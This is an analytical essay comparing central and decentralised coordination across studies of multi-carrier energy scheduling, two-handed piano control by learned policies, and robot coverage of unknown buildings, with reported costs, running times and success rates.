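*On the Smart Coordination of Flexibility Scheduling in Multi-Carrier Integrated Energy Systems* (Doh Dinga, van Rijn and colleagues, 2025) measures what a system gains and loses by giving up central control. Its simulations use German data on electricity, heat, hydrogen and transport, and cover periods of a day to a week with between 30 and about 350 agents. The agents are power generators and "prosumers", who both use and produce energy.

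The comparison covers three approaches. A central optimiser knows every agent's equipment and plans everything at once. In the price-response approach, a coordinator announces prices for every hour, agents reply with their plans, and the coordinator raises the price for any hour in which demand exceeds supply, much as Lange had proposed. This process takes about 1,000 rounds on average. In the market auction, agents use price forecasts to submit bids for each hour, and a market operator matches the bids once.

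| | Central optimiser | Price-response | Market auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What agents disclose | Everything | Their plans at the announced prices | Their bids |
| Cost above the optimum | 0 | Under 0.1% | 4.2% to 17% |
| Running time as agents are added | Grows roughly with the square | Grows roughly in proportion | Grows roughly in proportion, and most slowly |
| Problems solved within 48 hours when storage has on/off choices | All | About 27% | All |

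In the smallest problem, the auction cost €344.8 million, 9.7 percent more than the optimum of €314.2 million. Battery owners waited for the lowest forecast price, so their batteries did not help with an early-morning peak. An expensive oil-fired generator had to run instead, and the price rose to about €210 per megawatt-hour.

The loss depended heavily on how far ahead the agents looked and how detailed their bids were. It was largest, at about 17 percent, for 30 agents over a week when each looked only a day ahead. Looking a week ahead reduced it to 9.7 percent. In the smallest problem, doubling the number of price steps in each bid reduced the loss from 9.7 to 7.4 percent. With 310 agents and the more detailed bids, the loss was 4.2 percent, probably because individual agents' mistakes partly averaged out.

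The auction's remaining loss of 4 to 5 percent may come from its simple bidding rule, which Doh Dinga and colleagues describe as a proof of concept. They interpret the loss as inherent to decentralisation, but their own results make this doubtful. Agents in the price-response approach also kept their equipment data private and planned for themselves, yet they came within 0.1 percent of the optimum.

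Price-response often failed to settle under the rule that a battery cannot charge and discharge at the same time. A small price change could make a battery switch abruptly, and the plans kept swinging back and forth. As with indivisible goods, one price per hour may not be enough to coordinate all-or-nothing choices.

The auction was the fastest method overall, with throughput across all the problems about 30 percent higher than the central optimiser's on a 16-core laptop and up to 70 percent higher on a 128-core machine. Price-response was the slowest method for most problems on the laptop. The central optimiser was the fastest on small problems and solved every large one. For systems of this size, central planning therefore took more computing time and memory but did not fail. The simulations ran on single machines, where messages accounted for less than 2 percent of the running time, so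 the results do not reflect the delays of a real network.

### One policy for two hands

A central learner can also do worse because its learning problem is harder. In *MUSIC*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained simulated muscle-driven hands to play the piano. They compared one policy controlling both hands with a separate policy for each hand. All the policies received the same observations, including the positions of both hands.

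The separate policies played more accurately, and the joint policy typically needed about 30 percent more training iterations to reach the same performance. That difference is considerable, because training a pair of separate policies took about a week on one graphics processor. The joint policy could in principle have produced exactly the same movements, but it had to search for both hands' movements at once.

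The advantage of decentralised control depended on dividing the notes well between the hands. The researchers assigned notes to each hand by the clef in the score, and rewarded each hand for its own notes. Without this assignment, one hand could learn to stay away from all the keys and leave the work to the other, and the joint policy did better.

### Covering an unknown building

*On Mobile Ad Hoc Networks for Coverage of Partially Observable Worlds* (Meriaux, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared eight algorithms for deploying robots in an unknown building. Together, the robots had to see every part of the building while staying connected by lines of sight. The tests used 300 simulated buildings with five starting points each, and limited the number of robots and time steps.

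Only three algorithms covered every building. CADENCE and the older ISDA were central planners, and DADENCE was decentralised. Two other central planners, which placed robots in regular grids, often failed, as did the three other decentralised algorithms. One of those three moved robots by simulated forces, and the robots got stuck where the forces balanced. The other two learned their policies from rewards and did worst. They could solve the problem only when trained on a single building with at most five to ten robots.

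On average, DADENCE finished with about four fewer robots than CADENCE and used 79 fewer at its peak, but it took 3,100 more time steps. Its robots keep rearranging themselves, while CADENCE sends each one to a fixed corner. A central planner could follow DADENCE's rule too, so these differences come from the rules, not from who applies them.

DADENCE's robots also share everything they observe and check one another's intended moves before acting. They decide separately but with nearly the same information as a central planner. The three decentralised methods that failed did not have this information. Meriaux and colleagues argue that DADENCE would be more robust if a controller failed, but they did not test this.
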